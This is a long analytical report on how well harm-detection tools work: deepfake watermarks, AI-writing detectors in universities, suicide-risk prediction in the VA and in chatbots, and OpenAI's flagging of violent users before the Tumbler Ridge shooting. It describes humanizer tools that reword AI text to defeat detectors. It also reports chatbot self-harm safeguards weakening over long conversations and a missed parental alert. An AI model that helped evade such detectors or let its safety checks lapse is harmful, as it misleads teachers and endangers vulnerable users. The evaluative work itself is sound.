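SynthID's best-known success came in July 2026. US senator Mitch McConnell had been out of sight since going to hospital in June, and an AI-generated picture of him on life support spread on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture that had survived screenshots and reposting. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* called this the technology's first major real-world win. However, The Intercept had already mentioned a fake arrest photograph of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that was exposed using SynthID in January.

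Lead Stories also found the watermark, using OpenAI's detector. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, lists other signs of a fake, such as tangled tubes, waxy skin and the absence of any report from a credible news outlet. Fact-checkers would probably have reached the same conclusion without the watermark, though with less certainty and perhaps more slowly. The picture had gone viral before they published. The case is good evidence that the watermark survives on real platforms, but it doesn't show how many viewers later learned that the picture was fake or how many shares the watermark prevented.

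A few days later the opposite problem arose. On 12 July McConnell's office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility, and many people on social media called it AI-generated or years old. PolitiFact, another fact-checking organisation, ran it through OpenAI's and Google's detectors, and neither found a mark. This couldn't rule out AI generation because, as OpenAI warns, an AI-generated picture may have lost its mark or come from another company's generator. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, instead relied on two forensics experts, who found no evidence of AI generation.

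Marks on genuine photographs would be more useful in such a case. Google's latest Pixel and Samsung's recent Galaxy phones are supposed to mark every picture they take, according to heise's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*. Doubters could have checked the signature on such a photograph, provided it survived publication.

### Duties to label

Several governments now require marks or labels. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer generative AI have had to put machine-readable marks on its output since 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market had four more months to comply, so the September upload test took place before this requirement applied to them. The act also requires anyone who uses AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly, except people acting in a purely personal capacity, who may include a large share of social media users. Companies that break the rules risk fines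 of up to €15 million or 3% of annual revenue.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections, public security and other public interests. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not strictly require them.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU AI Act's marking duty. The California law requires large AI companies to embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer users a visible one. Both California and the EU require companies to provide a public detector, according to Indicator. China's internet regulator issued rules in 2025 requiring AI-generated content to be identified.

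A company can fulfil these duties to mark, disclose or provide a detector without finding out whether fewer people are deceived. The Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating results, because it requires measures against risks to be effective, but it doesn't prescribe how to measure the effect of a label.

Even counts of labels are hard to find. The act requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database, but users can't filter it for labelling decisions by the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues studied. Only Instagram's entries allow a meaningful breakdown for synthetic media. Between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.31% of Instagram's reported decisions concerned such content, and in 99.97% of those it had removed the post or shown it to fewer people. The entries don't show how many deepfakes Instagram labelled and left up.

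## AI-writing detectors in schools and universities

An essay copied from a chatbot seldom carries a watermark that a university can check, so AI-writing detectors have to rely on the text alone. Universities use them because a student who hands in a chatbot's essay may get an unearned grade and may learn less than they would have by writing it. A detector can also cause harm if it leads to a cheating accusation against a student who wrote the whole essay.

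Reducing one of these harms can increase another. A lower threshold catches more cheats but also flags more honest students. If students respond to a detector by using a program to disguise chatbot text, accusations may fall while unearned grades and lost learning stay the same.

### What the score measures

AI detectors only estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a text, as James Cook University's *Researchers warn AI detection tools unfit for student assessment* explains. Unlike plagiarism software, which finds the source that a student copied, they give a misconduct hearing no original to compare with the student's work.

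Some detectors base the estimate on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has a lower perplexity than human writing. The detector GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much the predictability varies across the text. Two competitors, Pangram and Originality.ai, train a classifier on examples of human and AI writing, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested all three detectors in June 2026.

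Early detectors did badly. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of its low accuracy. The same year, researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-written. People writing in a second language often stick to common words and phrases, which lowers perplexity. Critics still cite this test, for example in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) and *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026). HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) cites another test, in which detectors averaged 39.5% accuracy on unmodified AI text.

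Vendors report much better results. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a false positive rate of 0.004% on academic essays for the company's own detector and quotes Turnitin's figure of 0.51%. More than 16,000 institutions license Turnitin's software, according to Undark (2025).

### Newer tests

Four studies have measured false positives on text written before chatbot use was common. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 passages from reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés. Epoch AI used 495 passages by published authors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used essays that applicants sent to an American master's programme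 between 2020 and 2022.

| Test | What counts as a flag | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Score of 0.5 or more | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | "AI" verdict at default setting | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | Score of 0.5 or more | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Isley and colleagues | "AI" label (GPTZero: high confidence only) | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | Not tested |

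These rates are low, but none of the four tests included Turnitin, and one detector's false positive rate is a poor guide to another's. A free detector that Jabarian and Imas also tried flagged 95% of the human passages at the same threshold. Results for a single product also vary between tests. Originality.ai's false positive rate was 0.1% in one of these tests and 4% in another, and its competitor Pangram measured it at 9.24% in the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024).

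Raising the threshold doesn't always reduce false positives. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero's false positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The rate does depend on which labels count as a flag. When Isley and colleagues also counted low-confidence results and GPTZero's "mixed" label, which it gives to texts it rates as partly human, the false positive rate on the old essays rose to between 1.0% and 1.6%.

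Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others. This suggests that the bias from 2023 has faded in at least one detector, although master's applicants probably write better English than most learners. A detector without this bias would still flag international students more often if they use AI more. In the 2025 applications, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones.

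### What detectors miss

The three detectors in Epoch AI's test caught almost all AI writing produced from a simple prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. When the AI model first read five passages by an author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, and about a quarter of the scientific ones.

Detectors also miss a lot of text that AI has only rewritten. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 abstracts but missed 27% to 45% of AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field. The share it missed also depended strongly on which version of the AI model did the rewriting.

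Programs called humanizers reword AI text to evade detection. When Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through one called Undetectable AI, Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of them. Jabarian and Imas had found that a different humanizer barely affected Pangram, so evasion depends on the tool and probably on the version. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the reworded abstracts still made sense.

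The researchers also asked an AI model to improve abstracts that people had written themselves. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%. The researchers conclude that honest editing is riskier for a student than disguised cheating. This is a little unfair to the detectors, because the prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar and would break the rules of some courses. But the study shows that a teacher can't tell from a high score whose ideas are in the text.

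Karr and colleagues suspect that the detectors also treat subjects unevenly, because Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. However, it flagged none of the theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Theologians' prose can't have changed that much by itself in ten years, so more of them probably now write with AI.

### What misconduct figures count

UK universities confirmed 5.1 cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before, according to NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025). In a survey summarised in EdCentral's *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (2026), 94% of students used generative AI to support assessed work. This figure includes permitted uses, such as asking a chatbot to explain a concept, so it isn't a cheating rate.

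The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied gives a better idea of how much prohibited use can go unrecorded. It banned AI, and applicants signed a statement that they hadn't used it. In 2025, 56% of them still submitted at least one essay that GPTZero rated as mainly AI-written, compared with about 1% before ChatGPT. The admissions office didn't run a detector or systematically look for violations, so its records would have shown almost no cases. Detectors suit this kind of estimate well, because the researchers could tell from the older essays how many false flags to expect and didn't need to know whether any particular applicant had cheated.

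Markers notice little AI-written text on their own. In a blind test at the University of Reading, published in 2024, researchers submitted AI-written exam answers under the names of invented students, and markers failed to detect 94% of them.

Recorded cases therefore depend on enforcement as well as cheating. Leaving aside false accusations:

recorded cases = prohibited uses × share noticed × share reported × share upheld

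Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 students break the rules once a year (an invented figure). Then 1.6 recorded cases per 1,000 students would mean that universities caught 0.8% of the rule-breakers, and 5.1 would mean that they caught about 2.6%. The recorded rate could have tripled because universities caught a larger share, without any increase in cheating. Cheating with AI probably did increase in those years, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

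Enforcement also varies between universities. Glasgow had 130 suspected cases of AI cheating in 2023–24, up from 36, and Queen Mary in London had 89, up from 10, while some comparable universities reported only a handful (Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities*). Students at these universities are unlikely to differ that much. The University of East Anglia couldn't break its misconduct cases down by type because compiling the information would have cost too much (UEA's *FOI_25-271 Academic misconduct by category and policies on Artificial Intelligence*).

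None of these figures comes from a comparison of similar courses with and without a detector, so they can't show whether detectors reduce cheating. A university could make that comparison by switching its detector off in some departments a year before others. It could then measure the gap between each student's marks in coursework and in supervised exams, which AI-written coursework should widen. Counting flags wouldn't work, because the departments without a detector would have none.

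### Wrongful accusations

A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 200 of 20,000 honest essays. At the 0.51% rate Turnitin reports, it would flag 102, and at Pangram's 0.02% rate in the test on 5,000 abstracts, it would flag four.

A student's risk of being falsely flagged grows over a degree. Someone who writes 40 essays, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, has a 33% chance of at least one. In practice the errors are probably not independent, so fewer students would get a false flag but some would get several.

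Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, its vice provost, Davis (2026), writes that the university ran 148,547 pieces of work through the detector in a single term, which would mean about 1,485 false flags at a rate of 1%. This slightly overstates the problem, since it assumes that humans wrote all of them. Davis also reports that a third of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards from 2023 to 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's output was the only evidence. Some of those students may have cheated, but their instructors had accused them based only on a score that the university doesn't accept as sufficient evidence.

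In July 2025 the student ombudsman for England and Wales published six complaints about alleged AI use, including one from an autistic student who had received a mark of zero. It also criticised universities that relied too heavily on detectors (Library Learning Space, 2025). In the United States, a student at Adelphi University successfully sued after Turnitin's detector gave his essay an AI score of 100% and the university found him guilty of misconduct (Mondaq's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*).

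Students who are never accused may still worry about being accused. In a British survey, 75% of students who use AI reported some stress about false flags, as did 81% of international students (FE News, *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face ‘AI Detector Anxiety’*, 2026). The survey can't distinguish honest students from those who had cheated.

### The case for keeping detectors

Turnitin's James Thorley says that the company accepts missing some AI text to keep false positives low, and that a flag should be only one piece of evidence and the start of a discussion with the student (Powell, *Unis need ‘systemic overhaul’ to deal with AI use*). This is a reasonable way to use a detector with a low false positive rate, because an honest student who is wrongly flagged faces an awkward conversation, in which drafts and a good grasp of the essay should clear them. But the cases at Washington State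 show that some teachers won't treat a flag this way.

Detectors may also deter students who expect their teachers to check. The 56% in the master's programme shows that a ban and a signed promise aren't enough by themselves, but a detector might not have lowered the figure, since some applicants might have bought a humanizer.

A better argument for detectors is that teachers without one still suspect students of using AI. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers a set of essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. The officers' guesses had an AUC of 0.70, and of the essays they suspected, GPTZero rated about a third as human-written. They also gave suspected essays lower marks. In the real admissions data, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, adjusting for about 400 other characteristics. An honest applicant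 whose prose sounds like a chatbot's could face the same penalty, and can't appeal a suspicion that nobody recorded.

Training markers doesn't remove this problem. The Open University found that trained markers caught more AI answers but also made more false accusations (Mellor, in *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds*).

### Switching off

The University of Waterloo in Canada switched off Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025, citing unreliability and bias (University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025)). The reliability studies it cites date from 2023 and 2024, so they cover older detectors. The decision may still have been right, since the good recent results are for other companies' products. Davis lists six more American universities that have banned the detector in misconduct cases, including Berkeley and Michigan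 State.

Universities may cancel a detector for reasons other than its accuracy. Arcadia University let its contract lapse because of new terms (Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026)). Newcastle, Westminster and Southampton are giving up Turnitin altogether, including its plagiarism checker (Luckhurst (2026), in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts*).

The ombudsman for England and Wales tells universities to give accused students all the evidence, including any detector report, but doesn't forbid detectors (OIA's *Casework note*). England's university regulator, the Office for Students, went further in November 2026. Its director of strategy, Josh Fleming, said detectors aren't reliable enough for disciplinary use, according to 凤凰网's *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story. The regulator wants more in-person exams,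 presentations and oral exams, and threatens to fine universities that fail to prevent AI cheating.

Giving up detectors doesn't necessarily protect accused students. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures at all 140 UK universities and found that they increasingly rely on declarations, oral examinations and admissions of guilt, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect.

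A supervised exam makes it much harder to get an unearned grade, and nobody has to decide whether a machine wrote the answers. It does less to prevent lost learning, because students can still let a chatbot do the weekly exercises. Teachers may not find out how little the students have learned until the exam.

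## Predicting suicide risk, in hospitals and in chatbots

For most of the tools discussed so far, nobody has compared harm with and without the tool. The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) has done so for a programme that predicts suicide risk. Its researchers found fewer recorded suicide attempts among the patients the programme flagged, but no fall in suicide deaths. Chatbot companies now look for suicide risk among far more people, but their published figures mostly cover the chatbots' answers rather than what happened to users.

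### One patient in a thousand

The VHA's programme, REACH VET, started in 2017. Every month a statistical model estimates each patient's risk of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. It uses 61 items from the patient's health record, such as diagnoses, medication, hospital visits and earlier suicide attempts. The VHA flags the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest estimated risk, about 6,300 people nationwide. A coordinator alerts the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and tries to contact the patient. The clinician and patient may write a safety plan, which lists what the patient can do and who to call in a crisis.

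The developers of the original model judged it mainly by comparing the suicide rate in the flagged group with the average, and the flagged group's rate was 30 times as high. In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) calculated recall and precision for five months of 2018, when the VHA had 6.3 million patients.

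| Monthly average | Suicide deaths | Suicide attempts or deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Flagged patients | 3.4 | 325 |
| Recall | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Precision | 0.054% | 5.2% |

A random choice of 6,300 patients would include, on average, 0.18 patients who died by suicide that month. The model flags about 19 times as many of these patients but still misses 98% of them. Suicide is so rare that even a perfect model would have a precision of only 2.8% if it flagged 6,300 people.

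Precision is much higher for attempts and deaths together, at about one flagged patient in 19. That is a good reason for a clinician to call, since a call does little harm to the other 18, but a poor reason to keep anyone in hospital against their will.

### What changed for flagged patients

The model tends to flag patients when they are at their worst, so many of them would improve without any help. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the programme with that improvement. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, dealt with this by using "triple differences" on the records of 173,313 patients:

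1. They measured how an outcome changed for flagged patients between the six months before the flag and the six months after it.
2. They subtracted the change among patients just below the cut-off, who were in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%.
3. They ran the model on records from 2014–15, before the programme existed, and subtracted the difference they found there.

For example, the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points among flagged patients and by 4 points among those just below the cut-off, a difference of 6 points. In 2014–15 the falls were 7 and 3 points, a difference of 4. The programme's estimated effect is therefore a reduction of 2 percentage points in the share of patients with an attempt.

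The table gives the estimates after adjustment for age and sex.

| Outcome within six months | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments | +0.31 per patient |
| Share of appointments missed | −1 percentage point |
| New safety plan, among patients without a recent one | +8 points |
| Mental health admissions | −0.08 per patient |
| Days with an emergency visit | −0.03 per patient |
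| Recorded suicide attempt | −5 points |
| Suicide death | +0.07 points (95% interval −0.06 to +0.19) |

The size of the effect on attempts is uncertain, because adjustment raised the estimate from 2 points to 5 even though the groups differed little in age and sex. McCarthy and colleagues also found small differences in trend between the groups before anyone was flagged, which their method didn't fully remove. But clinicians who watch a patient more closely may record attempts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide some of the benefit.

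REACH VET is also one of the few tools with published data on how often clinicians act on its flags. In March 2017, clinicians reached 32% of flagged patients. By December 2018, they tried to contact 86% and reached 71% of those, or about 61% of everyone flagged.

### Why the deaths are hard to count

The result for deaths is too imprecise to show whether the programme prevents them. About 0.25% of the patients whom the model would have flagged in 2014–15 died by suicide within six months. Relative to that rate, the interval in the table runs from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about three quarters.

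Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, added patients flagged up to mid-2021 and followed them for up to two years. The estimated suicide rate was 25% higher with the programme over one year and 8% lower over two, but neither difference was statistically significant. They would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year. Collecting that many would take nearly 30 years at the rate patients entered the two risk groups in the first evaluation.

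Another possibility is that the programme prevents attempts but few deaths. Dent and colleagues note that, compared with people who survive an attempt, those who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often male and use more lethal methods. REACH VET may help these patients less.

Harris and colleagues suggest that the model's low accuracy may partly explain why the evaluation found no fall in deaths. It can't be the main reason, because the evaluation covered only patients above or just below the cut-off, so deaths that the model missed elsewhere could not have obscured a benefit among those it flagged. Low recall does limit what the programme can achieve for VHA patients as a whole. In 2014–15, 92 of the patients whom the model would have flagged died by suicide within six months. If VHA patients died by suicide as often then as in 2018, preventing all 92 deaths would have reduced the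 total by only about 2%. The reduction among all veterans would be smaller, since only 38% of the veterans who died by suicide in 2021 used the VHA.

The VHA is updating the model. The current version doesn't account for involvement with the police, courts or prisons. Veterans with such involvement have a suicide rate of about 150 per 100,000 a year, nearly four times that of other VHA patients, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. If the VHA introduced the new version at randomly chosen facilities first, in a cluster-randomised trial, researchers wouldn't have to rely on comparisons with patients from earlier years.

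### What people tell a chatbot

Health records can miss suicidal thoughts that patients don't tell their doctors about. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. A classifier that reads chatbot conversations could cover people like her, whom a hospital's model would probably miss.

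OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share stayed the same, about 1.35 million people have such conversations each week.

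The estimate is sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users, those users would make up a third of the estimated 0.15%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, but it doesn't give the system's recall or false positive rate.

### Who decides what a good answer is

In the same post, OpenAI reported that an updated version of its GPT-5 model gave "desired" answers in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version released two months earlier. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not an error rate for ordinary use. It estimated that undesired answers had become 65% less common in actual use.

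OpenAI defined "desired" in detailed guides to how the model should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, wrote ideal answers and rated responses, and an automated grader produced the 91%. Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time. The 91% can be higher because it measures how well answers fit OpenAI's guides, which settle questions on which clinicians disagree.

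Anthropic published similar figures for its chatbot, Claude, in December 2025. The company defines an "appropriate" answer using feedback from people, advice from its in-house experts and its own view of Claude's ideal character.

| Anthropic's test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations | 56% | 86% |
| Continuing real conversations begun by older models | 36% | 91% |

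The two models score almost the same on the single-message test, but the newer one does much better on the other two tests. A company that published only the first row would have made the older model look almost as safe as the newer one.

Better answers probably do some good, particularly if the chatbot stops giving people instructions for harming themselves. But a reply that recommends a helpline can count as compliant whether or not the user calls. Neither company reported how many users contacted a helpline, confided in someone or later attempted suicide. Anthropic also runs a classifier that shows a banner with crisis services when it detects signs of suicidal thoughts. The company didn't report the classifier's recall or the share of users who follow the banner's links.

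### Alerts to other people

ChatGPT can also alert someone the user knows. Adults can choose a trusted contact, and parents can link their account to their teenager's. For trusted contacts, OpenAI says that if its automated monitoring finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify the contact and encourages the user to reach out first. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation and decides whether ChatGPT should send the contact a brief message.

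Each step, from the classifier to the parental alert, can fail. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. In October 2026, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no alert arrived. The test can't show whether the classifier missed the conversations or reviewers decided against an alert. New accounts also have little history, so the result may not apply to a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months.

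OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use around the same time (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). The company plans a Community Safety Report for 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). It would be useful for that report to include the number of alerts and the time between a flag and an alert.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's systems scored every message he sent to ChatGPT and flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 181 with scores above 50% and 23 above 90%. The complaint alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. It also alleges that his last photograph, which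 showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said in its court reply that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, and it blamed "misuse" of the product in a passage that LexisNexis quotes. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context.

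The allegation about flags and OpenAI's reply could both be true. ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times without anyone at the company seeing a flag. In that case the classifier recognised the danger many times, but the action rate was low. One case can't show how often this happens, or whether a call to his parents would have saved him.

The complaint also compares two test results for GPT-4o, the model he used. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in a test of single prompts, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. In August 2025, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

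*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of making unfounded safety claims. The states' examples of harm include failures to discourage suicide.

### A detector trained on Reddit

A self-harm detector can also fail because its developers trained it on the wrong kind of text. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a detector built at IBM. They trained it on posts from two Reddit forums, SuicideWatch for examples of self-harm and a forum for teenagers for harmless examples. They then tested it on other posts from the same forums and on 20,000 prompts and responses from an internal chatbot.

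| Measure | Reddit posts | Chatbot logs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 30.2% |
| Recall | 96.0% | 36.0% |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 0.4% |

Accuracy, the share of all items that the detector classified correctly, went up even though the detector became much less useful. The published rates imply that 89 of the 20,000 items involved self-harm. The detector flagged 106 items, and 32 of those flags were correct. A program that never flagged anything would have been 99.6% accurate, slightly more accurate than the detector.

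Zhang and Ren say that too many false refusals made such detectors almost unusable. On these logs the misses look worse, since the detector missed 57 of the 89 harmful items and wrongly flagged only about 74 harmless items out of nearly 20,000. Detection may be even harder in practice, because the test included only items on which all five annotators agreed.

They tested one possible cause by having a language model paraphrase the Reddit posts. Recall fell from 96% to 70%, which suggests that the detector depended partly on how people write. Some of the drop may have occurred because the paraphrases sometimes left out whole sentences. The choice of forums probably mattered too, because a detector can tell SuicideWatch from a teenagers' forum by topic and style. Those cues are little help with a chatbot that also answers questions about software.

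The researchers added examples from the chatbot logs that the detector had wrongly flagged to its training data. After retraining, precision on the logs rose to 82% and recall to 93%. But the new examples came from the same source as the test data, and precision on a second set of chatbot data was still only 30–38%.

### Measuring what happens to users

A few days after a user sends a crisis message, a chatbot company could ask how they are and whether they contacted anyone. This would be cheap, and it would show whether people use the helplines that chatbots recommend. But the people in most danger may be the least likely to reply, and the replies would exclude anyone who had died. Users would also learn from the follow-up that the company had recorded their crisis, and someone else might see the message on a shared device. The company could reduce these problems by asking for permission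 in advance, though the users who agree may differ from those who don't.

Linking conversations to health records and death certificates would include people who don't answer surveys. Dent and colleagues could study deaths because the VHA can match its patients to national death records. A chatbot company would need to know users' real identities, and would be combining their most private conversations with their medical histories. An independent body could do the matching so that the company never sees the medical data and hospitals never see the chats. But some people confide in a chatbot because they don't want a doctor to know, and they might stop if they learned of the link.

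Less intrusive research is already possible. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave outside researchers information about clusters of Claude conversations, after its staff checked every cluster for privacy problems. The clusters can show what people talk about and how usage changes, but not what later happened to a particular person.

Neither surveys nor linked records would show what effect the chatbot had, because users who receive a crisis message are already at higher risk than others. To measure the effect, a company could randomly vary its responses, for example by offering some users a helpline number and others a direct connection to a counsellor, then compare how many in each group reach a person. Experimenting on people in a crisis without their consent is hard to defend, and withholding help would be worse. The objection to experimenting is weaker when experts consider both responses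 safe and don't know which is better, or when a company has to introduce a new feature gradually and chooses at random who gets it first.

Such a trial could detect a difference in helpline contacts fairly quickly. Detecting a difference in deaths would require far more people, but OpenAI's estimate implies that about as many users show signs of suicidal planning in one week as Dent and colleagues would need for their study. If those users' risk is similar to that of the VHA's patients, and enough of them agreed to have their data linked to death records, a chatbot company could answer a question in a year or two that would take the VHA decades.

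## Flagging violent intent in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI also monitors ChatGPT for users who may hurt other people, and it tells police about some who seem likely to attack. In 2025 it did not refer self-harm cases to police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In the best-documented case of possible violence against others, OpenAI's systems flagged a user in June 2025, but the company decided not to tell police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

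### From the flag to the attack

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gives the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February 2026. An automated system detected the user's account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referral at the time.

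The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees disagreed about the decision. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the chats, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police.

Who made the final decision is in dispute. Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the safety team. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs was involved (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

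After the ban, the user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users missed. Police say that on 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a member of staff at the local secondary school, and finally herself. About 25 people were injured. OpenAI found the second account only after police released her name.

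### Where the protection failed

The detector worked on Van Rootselaar's first account. OpenAI monitors ChatGPT, and its classifier flagged her among hundreds of millions of users, so a perfect benchmark score would not have changed what happened next.

The protection first broke down at the next step, action. OpenAI banned the account, which most companies would count as a success in their enforcement statistics. But a ban only takes away a chatbot. It doesn't warn anyone or remove a gun, so it could prevent an attack only if the attacker needed ChatGPT to carry it out. Displacement followed when the user moved to another account on the same service.

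The second account also makes it harder to judge how well the detector worked. OpenAI says it didn't know about that account until after the attack, so presumably no reviewer had read its chats. Outsiders can't tell whether the chats contained nothing alarming or the automated system missed something. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company has also gone to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

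### Would a referral have prevented it?

British Columbia is suing OpenAI and asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, "could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but nobody knows whether a call would have prevented it.

The police would have received a description of violent chats eight months before the attack, possibly without a target or a date. Officers might have visited and found nothing they could act on, or they might have found guns in the home and taken them away. Van Rootselaar already had a history of mental health contacts with police, according to Newswav's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. That history is a reason to doubt that one more contact would have stopped her. But officers who knew about it might have taken the chats more seriously than OpenAI's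 reviewers, who could see only what she had typed.

The same uncertainty applies to referrals in general. Police can prevent some attacks if they hear of them in time, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of how often its referrals lead to that.

### Looser criteria

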